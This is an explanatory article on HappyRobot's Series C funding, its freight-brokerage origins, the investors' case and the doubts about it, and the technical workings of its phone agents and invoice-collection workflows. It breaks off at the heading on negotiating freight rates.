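# HappyRobot's $150 million Series C at a $1.2 billion valuation

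## The funding round, the company and the freight trade it started in

HappyRobot is a San Francisco company that sells AI agents to large businesses. An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to take actions such as phoning a driver or changing a booking, as well as to produce text. HappyRobot's agents, which it also calls "AI workers", make and answer phone calls, write emails and update business records. On 4 August 2026 the company announced a $150 million Series C at a post-money valuation of $1.2 billion. A Series C is usually a start-up's third major sale of new shares to investors, after a Series A and a Series B. A post-money valuation is the value investors put on a company including the cash they have just invested, so the deal valued HappyRobot at $1.05 billion before the investment.

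The agents mostly do ordinary office work. SiliconANGLE's *HappyRobot raises $150M at $1.2B valuation to bring AI agents* (2026) describes one that spends the day calling or emailing a customer's staff to confirm that they will turn up for their next shift. It also keeps the calendar current and can call contractors when illness or holidays leave a gap.

### The terms

According to HappyRobot's own announcement, *We've Raised $150 Million in Series C Funding to Build Enterprise Superintelligence* (Dean, 2026), Prysm Capital led the round and Eurazeo co-led it. (HappyRobot uses "enterprise superintelligence" to mean a company-wide system that learns from the work its agents do and acts on what it learns.) Prysm is an American firm that invests in young companies already growing fast, and Eurazeo is a Paris-listed investment group with €40 billion under management. Fortune's *HappyRobot is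 worth $1.2 billion. Its founder says it’s just ‘getting started’* (Lazarus, 2026) and *HappyRobot Raises $150 Million Series C to Build Enterprise Superintelligence* (2026), from HappyRobot's law firm WilmerHale, instead describe the two firms as equal co-leads. The difference could matter because the lead investor normally negotiates the price, but none of the three accounts breaks the $150 million down by investor.

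The company and its lawyers give the amount as $150 million, as does one of the investors, the venture firm Kfund, in a post by Santos (2026), *Enterprise AI isn’t about answers, it’s about execution*. The Stack's *One to watch HappyRobot on building voice AI for enterprise agents* gives $143 million.

The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Base10 Partners invested again, as did Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives very young start-ups cash and a few months of coaching in return for a small stake. Dean calls the remaining investors "strategics", meaning investors with a business interest in what the company makes. The term fits some of them well. Koch Disruptive Technologies is the venture arm of the industrial group Koch, Orange is a French telecoms operator, T.Capital belongs to Deutsche Telekom, and Bankinter is a Spanish bank. Kfund and Endeavor Catalyst, however,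 are investment funds. The last investor, Wave-X, had also backed the previous round, according to Becker's *Series B Announcement*.

HappyRobot plans to spend the money on new AI capabilities for its platform, more connections to the software its customers already run, and the infrastructure to run agents in large numbers. It also plans to hire engineers, sales staff and teams to install agents inside customers' businesses. Dean names insurance, energy and utilities, telecoms and airlines as the industries the company is moving into, but doesn't say how much of the money will go to each.

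The announcement also puts HappyRobot's total funding at "around $200 million", rounded down from $211.5 million. The company had raised $17.5 million by the end of 2024, according to its *Series A Announcement*. It then raised $44 million in its Series B and $150 million in its Series C.

### One load and the calls it takes

Freight brokers were the first to use HappyRobot's phone agents. Suppose a food company in Dallas, the shipper, needs a truckload of goods delivered to Kansas City tomorrow. It may have regular trucking companies under contract, but they sometimes cancel, and trucks are hard to find on some routes. According to DAT's *What Is a Freight Broker and What Do They Do?*, shippers turn to a broker in these cases.

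A broker finds a trucking company, known in the trade as a carrier, to move a shipper's goods, and keeps the difference between what the shipper pays and what the carrier charges. It owns no trucks and never handles the goods. In an example from Redwood Logistics' *A Freight Broker Guide and What They Do?*, the broker charges the shipper $1,000, pays the carrier $900 and keeps $100. Before looking for a carrier, the broker has to know what the cargo is, where it is going from and to, the distance, and whether it needs special equipment or handling, according to a guide for shippers from the trucking company Schneider.

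The broker then posts the load on a load board, an online noticeboard where carriers look for work, and carriers call to ask about it. Pablo Palafox, HappyRobot's chief executive, acted out one of these calls in *1st time founder completely pivots after YC*, an episode of the Product Market Fit Show podcast from around the time of the Series A. He asked about a Dallas to Kansas City load he had seen online. HappyRobot's agent asked for the reference number on the posting, then for his motor carrier number, which identifies a trucking firm. It looked up the load and told him there was one pickup and one drop, with collection in Dallas between seven and nine that evening. Brokers have carrier sales representatives who handle these calls, and Palafox said they do it all day. Only one truck gets the load, so every other caller takes up a few minutes of a representative's time without getting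 the job.

If the caller wants the load, they negotiate a price with the broker's representative. Distance, the size of the load and the urgency of the delivery all affect the price. The shipper has already agreed to pay $1,000, so anything the representative concedes to the carrier comes out of the broker's $100, and a $50 concession halves it. The carrier often cannot check what the shipper paid. US rules let it review the broker's record of the transaction, but contracts between brokers and carriers frequently waive that right. The trucking regulator addressed these waivers in a 2024 proposal, FMCSA's *Transparency in Property Broker Transactions*.

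The calls continue after the price is agreed. Warehouses load and unload trucks by appointment, so somebody has to book a slot at the dock and rebook it if the truck runs late. While the truck is on the road, the broker makes "check calls" to ask the driver where it is and whether it will arrive on time. Afterwards, the broker has to chase the carrier for proof of delivery, the document showing that the goods arrived.

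Late trucks cost shippers money. Large retailers score suppliers on whether deliveries arrive on time and in full, and fine those that fall short. Palafox's brother Javier, another of HappyRobot's founders, used to pay such fines as finance chief at an olive oil company. The olive oil company paid a broker to manage its loads, but still hired interns to phone drivers, ask whether they were on schedule for the next day's delivery, and report problems such as flat tyres.

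When a16z invested in HappyRobot, Anish Acharya, a partner at the firm, said that even small and mid-sized freight brokers can make and receive hundreds or thousands of calls a day.

The trade had not moved all of this onto an app years ago mainly because the carriers are so small. Palafox put the share of US trucking companies with ten trucks or fewer at about 95%. A broker with a booking system would have to persuade thousands of tiny firms to use it, and those firms deal with other brokers too. They all have a phone, but Palafox said on the podcast that while some would accept one more app or dashboard, plenty would not.

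So brokers mostly looked for cheaper people to make the calls. *Investing in HappyRobot* (Acharya, Amble and Moore, 2024) reported that companies in the business were spending hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on offshore staff, and estimated the whole market for outsourced logistics office work at $26 billion. Some of the calls went to Colombia and Mexico, according to Izertis' interview with the founders, *We are constantly working on improving the bot's conversational intelligence*. Carriers don't have to do anything new to use an AI agent that talks on the phone, because drivers call the same number as before.

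### How the company got there

None of the founders set out to answer calls for freight brokers. Pablo Palafox met Luis Paarup, now the chief technology officer, on their second day of university in Spain in 2012, and as students they built an underwater robot for a competition. Pablo's brother Javier, who is ten years older and now chief operating officer, joined the olive oil distributor Deoleo and became chief financial officer of its North American business, according to Upstarts Media's *The Spanish Founder Trio Turning On AI Agents For Logistics Giants*.

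Pablo Palafox was a doctoral student in Munich, working on computer vision (software that recognises what is in an image), until he left in February 2022 to start a company. He said on the podcast that he quit his PhD, and FreightWaves' short biography, *Pablo Palafox*, gives the same account, but Upstarts Media says he finished it.

The founders' first product made artificial images for training image-recognition software. To train software to spot drones, for example, it placed 3D models of drones in virtual scenes. The founders worked on it for three months without speaking to a customer. Their first user, a German start-up that wanted to recognise different types of roof for solar panels, did not pay. That summer they switched to an image-labelling tool. If a user marked one strawberry, the software found the strawberries in all the other images. Some robotics companies paid for this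 tool, and according to Izertis the name HappyRobot comes from those customers, although Upstarts Media reports that the company started under a different name.

The tool was hard to sell. The firms that most needed computer vision, such as the self-driving car companies Waymo and Cruise, considered it too important to buy from a start-up, and there were too few other customers. Y Combinator rejected the founders' first application. Array Ventures, a San Francisco investor, gave them $500,000 for roughly a tenth of the company and later invested about the same amount again. In 2023 the founders reapplied to Y Combinator with about $70,000 in annual recurring revenue. It accepted them but warned that they had to show they could sell to large enterprises.

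Halfway through Y Combinator's programme, HappyRobot's founders turned to satellite-imagery companies, without much luck. On demo day, when the start-ups present to investors, Palafox pitched the computer-vision product as planned, though he had already messaged the partner in charge of his group to say the company was dropping it.

He calls the month that followed, September 2023, "pivot hell". The founders considered an AI English tutor and built an assistant for researching public companies. At the start of that year they had dismissed language models as a fad, which Palafox now calls their biggest mistake. Paarup wanted to do something with voice. A Y Combinator partner told them to avoid healthcare and finance and try something simpler, like moving companies, which they were already looking at. Moving companies turned out to be a poor market, but Javier remembered the interns and their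 phone calls. By November the three were contacting freight companies with a prototype they had built in a few days.

The first customer for the phone agents signed in about February 2024, for $1,000 a month. Circle Logistics, a broker with close to $1 billion in revenue, became the largest early customer. By the time of the podcast, annual recurring revenue (a year's worth of subscription income at the current rate) had reached $2.2 million.

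In December 2024 a16z led a $15.6 million Series A, with Y Combinator and the venture arm of the trucking and logistics company Ryder also investing, and Acharya joined the board. Base10 led the $44 million Series B nine months later. Base10's co-founder Adeyemi Ajao, who is also Spanish, had met Pablo Palafox at a pickup football game when HappyRobot was still applying to Y Combinator, and the two kept playing every Monday. The new investors included Tokio Marine, a Japanese insurer. HappyRobot did not disclose a valuation, but Soni's Reuters report, *HappyRobot raises $44 million to expand AI agents for freight operators*, put it at around $500 million, citing an unnamed source, and Upstarts Media heard a similar figure. Both rounds were sales of preferred stock, according to WilmerHale's *HappyRobot Secures $44M in Series B Funding* (2025). Holders of preferred stock usually get their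 money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Led by | Valuation | Customers at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | December 2024 | $15.6 million | a16z | Not given | More than 50 |
| Series B | September 2025 | $44 million | Base10 | About $500 million (unnamed source) | More than 70 enterprises |
| Series C | August 2026 | $150 million | Prysm Capital, with Eurazeo | $1.2 billion post-money | More than 150 enterprises |

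The customer counts are the company's own. The first may not be comparable with the other two, because HappyRobot counted customers of every size in 2024 and has since counted only "enterprise" ones. The number of enterprise customers roughly doubled in the eleven months between the Series B and the Series C. Over about the same period, the company grew from two offices to eight, across North America, Europe, Latin America and Australia. It had around 70 staff at the Series B, most in San Francisco and Madrid.

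HappyRobot has also expanded beyond logistics customers. In announcing the Series B, Becker named DHL, Ryder and other companies that move or store goods. By then the agents could also handle email, text messages and WhatsApp, and HappyRobot had recently started working with energy companies. The customer list released with the Series C still includes DHL, along with Uber, the freight forwarder Kuehne + Nagel, and the Spanish energy companies Naturgy and Repsol.

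## The investors' case and the doubts

HappyRobot tells investors that an agent already working in a business learns things about it that a later competitor will struggle to find out. The company's essay *Enterprise Superintelligence* makes this argument most fully, but it contains no figures or customer examples to support its premises.

### The company's argument

HappyRobot begins its essay by arguing that language models get cheaper, faster and more capable every quarter, and that different suppliers' models are becoming alike. Yet AI still does only a marginal share of companies' work on its own. The company reasons that if everyone can buy a capable model, something else must be holding automation back.

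That doesn't quite follow, since companies might also automate little because models still make too many mistakes on long jobs, or because large firms take years to change. HappyRobot blames a lack of context, its word for knowledge of how a particular business runs, most of which nobody has written down. The representative who finds trucks for the Dallas food company might know that one warehouse turns away drivers who arrive early, that a certain carrier always settles for $50 less than it first asks, and that the food company would rather pay extra than miss a delivery to its biggest customer. An agent without that knowledge could hold a fluent phone call and still book the wrong truck. In a post about its forward deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's business to build and adjust the agents, HappyRobot says AI projects rarely fail because of the models alone.

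The essay's boldest claim is that a system can gain context only by doing the work, not by reading the company's documents or through fine-tuning (further training on the company's own data). On this view, an agent that chases unpaid invoices learns who really approves payments because it has to get them approved.

HappyRobot's own history counts against this. Palafox told Lazarus that the real breakthrough came from sitting next to customers' operators and seeing how they did their jobs, so people gained the context by watching. On 18 November 2026 the company announced Surface, software that applies the same idea by recording employees' screens, with their consent, before any agent starts work. According to Europa Press' *Surface, la herramienta de HappyRobot para entender los procesos de la empresa* (2026), a HappyRobot agent asks the employee during the recording why they take certain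 steps or how they deal with an exception. Surface then compares several people's recordings, maps the process and links each finding to the moment that supports it. A small group of customers is trying it, and the company has no quantitative results yet.

If Surface works, a supplier can gain context by watching the work as well as by doing it, and a competitor could build a screen recorder too. The premise still holds in a weaker form, which is that a supplier needs the customer to give it access, whether to watch or to work. HappyRobot says something close to this near the end of the essay, where it calls access to workflows the defining constraint.

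HappyRobot pictures a company's work as a pyramid. The base consists of repetitive, high-volume tasks, such as check calls to drivers. The top consists of rarer decisions that depend on the state of the whole business, such as which customer to disappoint when there are too few trucks. HappyRobot places most of the economic value at the top but argues that no system can start there, because it would lack the context gained from doing the simpler work first.

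The company also concedes that the technology for the base is "already commoditizing", or becoming cheap and interchangeable. Much of the work HappyRobot is known for belongs to that base. The high valuation therefore depends on the company moving beyond it, which had barely begun at the Series B. At that time, Palafox described the product to Upstarts Media as three layers: agents that talk and write to people at the bottom, software that triggers their calls and tasks in the middle, and a "frontal lobe" at the top that would use the customer's own data to suggest improvements to the business. The top layer was still in development.

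It is also unclear how much routine calls reveal about higher-level decisions. A broker could use data from thousands of check calls to see which carriers run late and choose between them, but not to learn how its sales director ranks customers.

HappyRobot proposes to carry knowledge upwards through what it calls a single state graph, a shared record of a company's customers, shipments, invoices, decisions and history. Every agent and employee would use it, and every interaction would update it. Most companies keep this information in pieces, and HappyRobot argues that a separate agent for each department would learn only that department's piece. With a shared record, if a customer service agent learned that a Kansas City warehouse refuses deliveries after three o'clock, the agent that books trucks and the one that disputes late-delivery fines would have that information too. HappyRobot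 says in a user tutorial that its agents update a lasting memory after every completed task and record how they resolved difficult cases.

So each deployment at a customer should be faster than the last. This is the easiest of the essay's claims to check, but the company hasn't published the numbers. In announcing the Series C, Dean said a customer's first agents typically go live within 4 to 12 weeks but gave no figure for later ones.

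HappyRobot concludes that the company that does the work early will be hard to replace. It calls the accumulated understanding of the business the "real moat" in enterprise AI, using investors' term for whatever keeps competitors out.

### What "enterprise superintelligence" means

HappyRobot uses "enterprise superintelligence" to mean the state an enterprise reaches when a system has captured its operational knowledge, which the essay lists as "every entity, workflow, decision, and pattern of behavior". Strictly, the term does not refer to the system itself, which learns from agents' work and acts on it.

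Superintelligence usually means an AI that exceeds people across most fields. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise forecasts built on that idea and object to treating AI like a separate species. HappyRobot's definition doesn't require the software to be better than the staff at any task. A freight broker could in principle meet it with a system that had thorough information on only the broker's own loads, carriers and customers. Palafox's shorter version in the funding announcement also includes people, with agents and employees learning from one another.

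In another way, the definition is hard to meet, because no company is likely to capture every decision it makes. HappyRobot also gives no test for whether a customer has reached that state or how close it is. "Enterprise superintelligence" is more useful as a description of HappyRobot's direction than as a milestone investors could hold the company to.

### What the investors say they are paying for

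Kerry Wei, a partner at Prysm Capital, said in the announcement that coordination, meaning the calls, emails and handoffs between people, makes up a surprising share of costs in many industries. Getting an agent to do one task is increasingly simple, Wei said, but getting agents through a process with many steps is far harder. Wei thinks HappyRobot has built what was missing, without requiring customers' employees to adopt anything new: controls over the agents, connections to people and software, and a layer that holds context. Wei told Lazarus that unanimous feedback from customers had been convincing, as had a founding team that was "not trying to be a cool AI startup". Lazarus doesn't report how many customers Prysm spoke to or who chose them.

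Anne-Charlotte Philbert of Eurazeo contrasted HappyRobot with AI that makes individual employees more productive. According to Philbert, HappyRobot automates operations from end to end, and Eurazeo wants to help it do so across Europe.

Kfund's argument is the closest to the essay's. Santos argues that large companies were held back by poor coordination rather than a lack of information. Santos considers it fairly easy to build an impressive demonstration but very hard to get AI into a company's critical operations. Santos also writes that each new deployment adds knowledge of how enterprises work to the platform, which makes the product better and harder to replace.

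Andreessen Horowitz has changed its case the most. In December 2024 Acharya and colleagues wrote almost entirely about freight calls. They said that brokers could answer every call at once, that calls took a third of the usual time, and that the agents ran on HappyRobot's own models, trained for logistics. By August 2026 Acharya was describing a platform for many industries. Acharya told Lazarus that the company had got there by first solving the very hard problem of negotiating freight prices without the model "hallucinating", or making things up. An agent that occasionally offered a driver a million dollars would be a serious liability.

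The company's claimed advantage changed over those twenty months. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz cited its specially trained models as one of its attractions, and in 2025 Palafox told Upstarts Media that building so much in-house set the company apart technically. The essay now says the moat is "not even the underlying model". The change may be sensible, since companies learn what their customers value and general models have improved enormously since 2024. But one advantage that investors once paid for has faded in less than two years, which is a reason to ask how long the next will last.

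At least one strategic investor, Koch, is trying out the product. EconoTimes' *Koch Tests HappyRobot AI Agents for Recruiting and HR Support* (2026) reports that Koch and HappyRobot held a two-day workshop in Wichita, Kansas, and built prototypes that screen job candidates and answer employees' routine questions. Koch has given no performance data or date for wider use. A shareholder's interest is also weaker evidence of demand than an order from a company with no stake.

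None of the four firms mentions enterprise superintelligence in explaining its investment. They talk mostly about getting agents to complete long, messy processes in real companies. They could be right about that even if no agent ever reaches the top of the pyramid, though HappyRobot would then probably be worth less than the essay implies.

### If the models keep improving

HappyRobot treats better models as good news because it can use them too, but they could also shrink its head start. The essay lists the places where a company's knowledge is held: customer databases, ticketing systems, spreadsheets, call recordings, Slack messages and employees' memories. Software can read all of these except the last. If a general-purpose model could go through two years of a broker's recorded calls and emails, work out how the staff handle each kind of exception, and then ask them about the gaps, a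 new supplier might learn in weeks what HappyRobot's agents had taken a year to pick up. The company expects models to keep improving quickly but doesn't explain why they wouldn't also get better at learning how a business works.

The best reply is that records show what people did but often not why. A broker's files might show that a representative paid $50 over the usual rate on one load, but not that the shipper had threatened to leave. Surface prompts employees for their reasons to fill this gap. A supplier also has to persuade the customer to hand over two years of calls.

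In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) independently argue that the speed of human and organisational change will do more than improvements in AI to determine how fast it transforms society, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. If they are right, a much better model would not immediately let a newcomer replace HappyRobot everywhere or let HappyRobot spread across its customers.

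Their bottlenecks, however, are regulation, professional norms, inertia and political resistance. Their main example is the clinical trials that a new drug has to go through no matter how quickly AI discovers it. HappyRobot's bottleneck is missing knowledge, which software might capture. Even if software captured everything about how an insurer handles claims, the insurer's lawyers could still take a year to let it settle one.

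HappyRobot avoided much of this in freight because drivers could keep phoning the same number. Avoiding it should get harder in higher-level work, where an agent would decide which customers get served first and managers would have to give up some authority.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks where success is easy to verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. This fits the pyramid quite well, since anyone can check a task near the base, such as whether a driver confirmed an arrival time, but nobody can be certain about a decision higher up, such as which customer to put first. The gap supports HappyRobot's decision to start at the base and gives some reason to doubt that it will move up quickly. However, the evidence comes from a field far from HappyRobot's business, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents.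 The essay also announces a new research organisation and presents the point about organisations as part of its founders' worldview, which they plan to test in future research. It makes HappyRobot's premise more plausible but doesn't show that context in particular is what holds companies back.

### Who owns the knowledge

A customer that wants to leave HappyRobot would already have most of the underlying data, because its emails, bookings and shipment records sit in its own systems. It could give these to another supplier. It might find it harder to take the state graph, the instructions HappyRobot's engineers wrote for each process, and the tests they use to check the agents' work. The difficulty would depend on what the contract lets the customer export and whether another supplier's software could use it.

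A purchasing manager who reads in the essay that the supplier's accumulated knowledge of the business is its moat has good reason to ask for that knowledge in a portable form before signing. Large companies such as DHL and Repsol have the bargaining power to ask. Even so, a customer with the right to leave may stay because the agents work and retraining a replacement would be inconvenient. Many business software companies keep customers this way, but it is a weaker hold than the one HappyRobot describes.

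What HappyRobot learns from one customer may also be of little use with the next. The company calls context "private, specific", and it says in its post on deployment engineers that every enterprise "runs on its own logic". If so, its agents should learn very little from a year of work at DHL about how Naturgy handles a complaint about a gas bill. Santos nevertheless expects each deployment to improve the platform's grasp of enterprise workflows. *HappyRobot*, a profile of the company by Sacra, which researches private companies, also claims that millions of logistics conversations improve performance for all customers.

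Both can be partly true. Skills such as coping with a bad phone line or negotiating a price should carry over, as should connections to widely used software. But knowledge of the rate a particular carrier will accept from a particular broker should not carry over, and brokers that compete for the same trucks would object if it did.

The valuation depends partly on how much of what HappyRobot learns from one customer applies to others. Knowledge that stays private to one customer helps HappyRobot keep that customer and sell it more, but doesn't make the next customer cheaper to win. If most of its knowledge is private, HappyRobot would have a strong position with the businesses it already serves and hardly any advantage with the thousands it doesn't.

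### Software or consulting

Investors usually pay more for a dollar of software revenue than for a dollar of consulting revenue, because a software company can sell another copy at little extra cost, while a consultancy has to hire more consultants. HappyRobot has some features of both. According to HappyRobot's *The Platform*, its engineers lead the building in most engagements, and the same team stays on after the agents go live to support new uses. The Next Web's *HappyRobot raises $150m Series C to put AI agents to work* calls this model "less a product than an ongoing engagement".

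At the time of the Series B, Palafox told Upstarts Media that the agents still needed human tinkering to work well, as did those of every other company selling them. Palafox also accepted a comparison with Palantir, the data software company known for sending engineers to work at customers' sites, but said HappyRobot relied less on services.

The investor Tunguz argues in *What happens when technology evolves faster than your sales process can adapt?* that engineers of this kind don't pay for themselves on contracts worth about $100,000 or less, and that a $200,000 engineer on a $10,000 contract makes no sense. HappyRobot's first freight customer was close to the second case, paying $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. Its large customers today can presumably bear the cost much better. A $200,000 engineer looking after one customer that pays $400,000 a year would take up half the revenue, but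 only an eighth if the same engineer could look after four such customers.

HappyRobot answers that deployment is part of the product, because engineers start the agents' learning and the platform keeps what the agents learn. If so, each deployment should need less engineering time than the last. If it doesn't, the company will have to hire engineers about as fast as it wins work, as a consultancy does. Tunguz considers the model standard for selling to mid-sized and large companies, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar services. HappyRobot's reliance on engineers therefore seems less odd, but it also does less to distinguish the company from others.

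Sacra's profile of HappyRobot predates the Series C and deals mainly with logistics. Sacra expects the cost of the engineers and of running AI models to reduce HappyRobot's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. But it expects the specialised freight connections to let the company charge more than sellers of general automation tools can. Sacra also worries that large logistics companies will give customers similar AI at no extra charge, and that a freight downturn would make workers easier to find and automation less urgent.

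### Four questions that evidence could answer

Ajao of Base10 told Upstarts Media at the Series B that the investment was "very much a Rorschach test". Anyone who believed agents would do less than a tenth of what was promised would not find HappyRobot very interesting, Ajao said, while someone more hopeful might see the company that writes the playbook for agents in other industries. Before investing, Base10 called customers, who said they "know it's not magic".

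Investors had to rely more on belief then than they do now. HappyRobot has grown since, so there is more to measure. The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Do the agents work? The evidence would be the share of tasks they finish correctly without a person's help, in processes with many steps as well as in single calls, and what their mistakes cost. Measurements by customers or outsiders would count for more than the company's own.
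2. Do they carry over to other industries? If they do, HappyRobot should need fewer hours of engineers' time for its tenth energy company or insurer than for its first, and the agents should perform about as well there as in freight.
3. Can rivals copy them? This depends on how long another supplier, or a customer's own engineers, would take to match HappyRobot's agents in a business where they already work, and on how many customers switch when their contracts end.
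4. Does the business support a $1.2 billion valuation? The answer needs HappyRobot's revenue, how much of it remains after the company has paid for models and engineers, and whether existing customers keep spending more.

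## How an agent handles a call and completes a task

A HappyRobot phone agent consists of several programs working in turn, with a language model in the middle and ordinary code around it. Mistakes can start in any of them. If an agent offers a driver the wrong load, the model may have reasoned badly, or the transcription software may have given it the wrong reference number.

### From the phone line to a spoken reply

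Suppose a driver calls about the Dallas to Kansas City load. The broker's phone provider passes the call to HappyRobot's gateway using SIP, the standard method of setting up calls over the internet. According to HappyRobot's *Technical overview*, the gateway converts calls from many providers, including Twilio and Vonage, into one format, so later parts of the system don't depend on the broker's provider. One voice server can handle 200 simultaneous calls, according to *Inside HappyRobot's workflow engine* (Pahawa, 2026).

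The software first has to separate speech from everything else on the line, which in a truck cab can include the engine, a radio and a second person. A voice activity detector marks the stretches of sound that contain speech, and the later stages work on those. HappyRobot says these detectors still struggle with noise, with people talking over each other and with short or hesitant answers, so they can miss a quick "yep". Collecting more sound before deciding would reduce the mistakes but slow down every reply. To address this, HappyRobot removes noise and combines the detector with the transcriber.

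The transcriber turns the speech into text. Accents, trade jargon and side conversations cause errors. Errors in numbers are especially troublesome because one wrong digit makes a lookup fail, while a sentence with one wrong word is usually still understandable. If a transcriber got 99% of digits right and its mistakes were independent, it would still get a six-digit motor carrier number wrong about 6% of the time. The lookup might then return nothing or a different trucking company.

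HappyRobot's *Conversational AI* describes several transcription services running in parallel, so that another can take over immediately if one fails. The company tunes them for order numbers and account references, and gives them each customer's vocabulary, such as product codes and carrier names. After the call, it produces a second, more accurate transcript for analysis and auditing, but by then the agent has already acted on the first.

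It is less clear how much of this HappyRobot built itself. Becker (2026), in *Best AI Voice Types for Customer Success*, claims that the company has its own speech-to-text engine and did not assemble its voice software from different vendors' parts. That is hard to reconcile with the parallel transcription providers. Elsewhere, HappyRobot claims only that it builds or fine-tunes components where bought ones fall short, which fits its technical documents better. Those documents consistently list speech synthesis and turn-taking among the parts it makes in-house.

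The agent also has to detect when the driver has finished speaking, because people pause mid-sentence, especially in the middle of numbers. The agent cuts the driver off if it replies too soon, but if it waits too long, the driver may start talking again. An end-of-turn model uses the length of the pause, the pitch of the voice and the wording to predict whether the driver has finished. For example, "My MC number is four one seven" is clearly unfinished, even if a second of silence follows it.

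LiveKit, which sells tools for building voice agents, has measured this trade-off for its own end-of-turn model. The average delay was 543 milliseconds with a 5% limit on how often the model wrongly cut speakers off, and 295 milliseconds with a 10% limit. HappyRobot fine-tunes its own end-of-turn models on situations its customers face, but the 240-millisecond reply shown on its website comes from a mock-up of a call, so it isn't comparable with LiveKit's results. The phone provider Telnyx offers a simpler remedy for numbers, a setting that makes the agent wait longer while a caller reads one out.

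Next, the language model receives the driver's words, along with its instructions and the conversation so far. It either writes a reply or requests a tool, which is an action the agent's builder has made available, such as looking up a load, sending a text message or transferring the call. Here the model would request a lookup with the reference number, receive the pickup time and put it into a sentence. It could also choose the wrong tool, enter the wrong reference number, or skip the lookup and make up a time.

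All of this takes time, especially when a lookup is slow. HappyRobot's older post *Building AI workers, fine-tuned for logistics* described filling pauses with phrases such as "let me check" and switching to another language model when one became slow.

Phone calls also posed a problem for HappyRobot's workflow engine, the software that runs the rest of the job. The engine normally starts each step as soon as the previous one finishes, but a call can last up to an hour, and the agent may need the engine's help during the call. Pahawa explains that the engine pauses the main sequence until the call ends. Meanwhile, the voice server sends the engine a message whenever the agent needs to use a tool or transfer the caller.

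Finally, a speech synthesiser reads out the model's reply. It must infer the intonation from context, since "She didn't go?" and "She didn't go." contain the same words. Numbers are hard at this step too. Cordova (2026) writes in *How A/B tests compound agent intelligence* that callers who hear garbled digits ask the agent to repeat them and become more likely to hang up, and a HappyRobot experiment with three voices found that the choice of voice affected sales. HappyRobot makes its own synthesiser for phone lines and, according to its engineering blog, improves the synthesiser's delivery with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

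The driver may speak while the agent is talking. According to LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling*, an agent that stops whenever it detects speech will also stop for "mm-hmm", a cough or a sigh. HappyRobot uses separate models to distinguish these from a real attempt to speak. After a real interruption, the system has to stop both the language model and the audio at once. If it stops only the language model, the caller keeps hearing speech that is already in the queue, and if it stops only the audio, the model keeps working on a reply that won't be used, according to a conference talk written up by AI Engineer (2026).

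HappyRobot says its voice system uses ten models. It also says it is working towards a single model that takes in speech and produces speech directly, which would remove some of the handoffs between models where errors can occur. But reviewers might have less to inspect. The current design keeps a written record of the transcriber's output and the model's reply, so reviewers can see which was wrong.

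### Collecting an overdue invoice in six steps

A conversation is usually only part of an agent's task. *Leverage high-performance, cost-optimized models with HappyRobot* (Tewari, 2026) divides collecting an overdue invoice into six steps. Three use a language model and three are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code runs them and the same input always gives the same result.

| Step | What happens | Model or code |
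|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the account | Read the invoices and past payments from the business's database | Code |
| 2. Classify it | Read earlier emails and decide whether the debtor disputes the bill, is short of cash, has found a billing error or isn't responding | Model |
| 3. Hold the conversation | Phone the debtor, respond to objections and negotiate a promise to pay | Model |
| 4. Check against policy | Compare the amount and terms with the business's rules | Code |
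| 5. Extract the promise | Find the date, amount and payment method in the transcript | Model |
| 6. Write it back | Update the database and schedule the follow-up | Code |

The model handles the steps that involve language, because no programmer could list every way a debtor might say "you'll have it once my own customer pays me". The other steps have one right answer, so code can handle them. If the business allows at most three instalments, a line of code can reject any proposal for more, whatever the debtor says. HappyRobot's *The Agentic and Deterministic Hybrid Enterprises Need* makes the same argument from the history of office automation. Older systems were reliable but broke down when a person left the script, while language models can handle unscripted replies but don't guarantee a particular output. Salesforce says it has sold a similar mixture since February 2026.

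Code also controls what happens when something breaks. If the database doesn't respond in step 1, the workflow can try again a set number of times at set intervals, then log the failure or pass the case to a person. HappyRobot's *Workflow logic* describes such branches as explicit paths that the agent follows whenever the condition is met. A builder can also test one part, such as the identity check, on its own and reuse it in other workflows.

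The order of Tewari's steps is odd, though. Step 4 checks the amount the debtor has promised, but the workflow doesn't extract that amount until step 5. More importantly, both steps come after the conversation. If the agent mistakenly agrees to five instalments, the check will find the error only after the debtor has hung up believing there is a deal, and somebody will have to call back to withdraw it.

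In HappyRobot's own description of a collections call, code keeps any plan the agent offers within the company's guidelines. This requires a check before the agent makes the offer. The platform allows this because agents can use tools during a call, so Tewari's list is probably a simplification. A business buying such a system should still ask when each check runs during the call.

Code can't repair a bad input either. If the debtor says "the fifteenth" and the model in step 5 extracts "the fifth", step 6 will write the fifth into the database, and the debtor will get a reminder ten days before the money is due.

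### Choosing a model for each step

HappyRobot lets the builder pick a different model for each step that needs one. Options include models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, and those available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many suppliers' models. In the collections example, Tewari would use one of the most capable models for the conversation and much cheaper ones to classify the account and extract the promise. The deterministic steps use no model, so fetching 10,000 accounts involves no model charges.

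Tewari credits Acharya with naming this approach "allocation by upside", which means paying for a better model only where better judgement earns more money. In Acharya's version, the most advanced models handle sales and collections, while open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) handle operations and support.

The expensive model might be worth paying for in the conversation. Suppose it costs 20 cents more per call, or $2,000 more over 10,000 calls, and raises the share of debtors who promise to pay from 20% to 21%. The business would get 100 more promises, or $30,000 in promised payments if the average promise is worth $300. In step 5, both models would nearly always find the same date in the transcript, so the extra spending would bring almost no benefit.

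HappyRobot lets customers test such guesses by splitting live calls at random between two models and keeping everything else the same. Each call stays with one model throughout. The customer then sees the difference in results, with a measure of statistical uncertainty, next to the cost of transcription, speech and language models. This is a much better method than listening to a few calls and choosing the model that sounds cleverer. (The effect of model costs on HappyRobot's own profit is a separate matter.)

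The result still depends on whether the customer counts promises or payments. Cordova notes that a payment may not arrive until days after a call, so HappyRobot counts the debtor's agreement during the call instead. A more persuasive model could get promises from people who can't keep them. If half of the 100 extra promises were not kept, the gain would drop to $15,000. The test would not show this, so the customer would have to compare the promises with its bank records later.

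### Negotiating a freight rate

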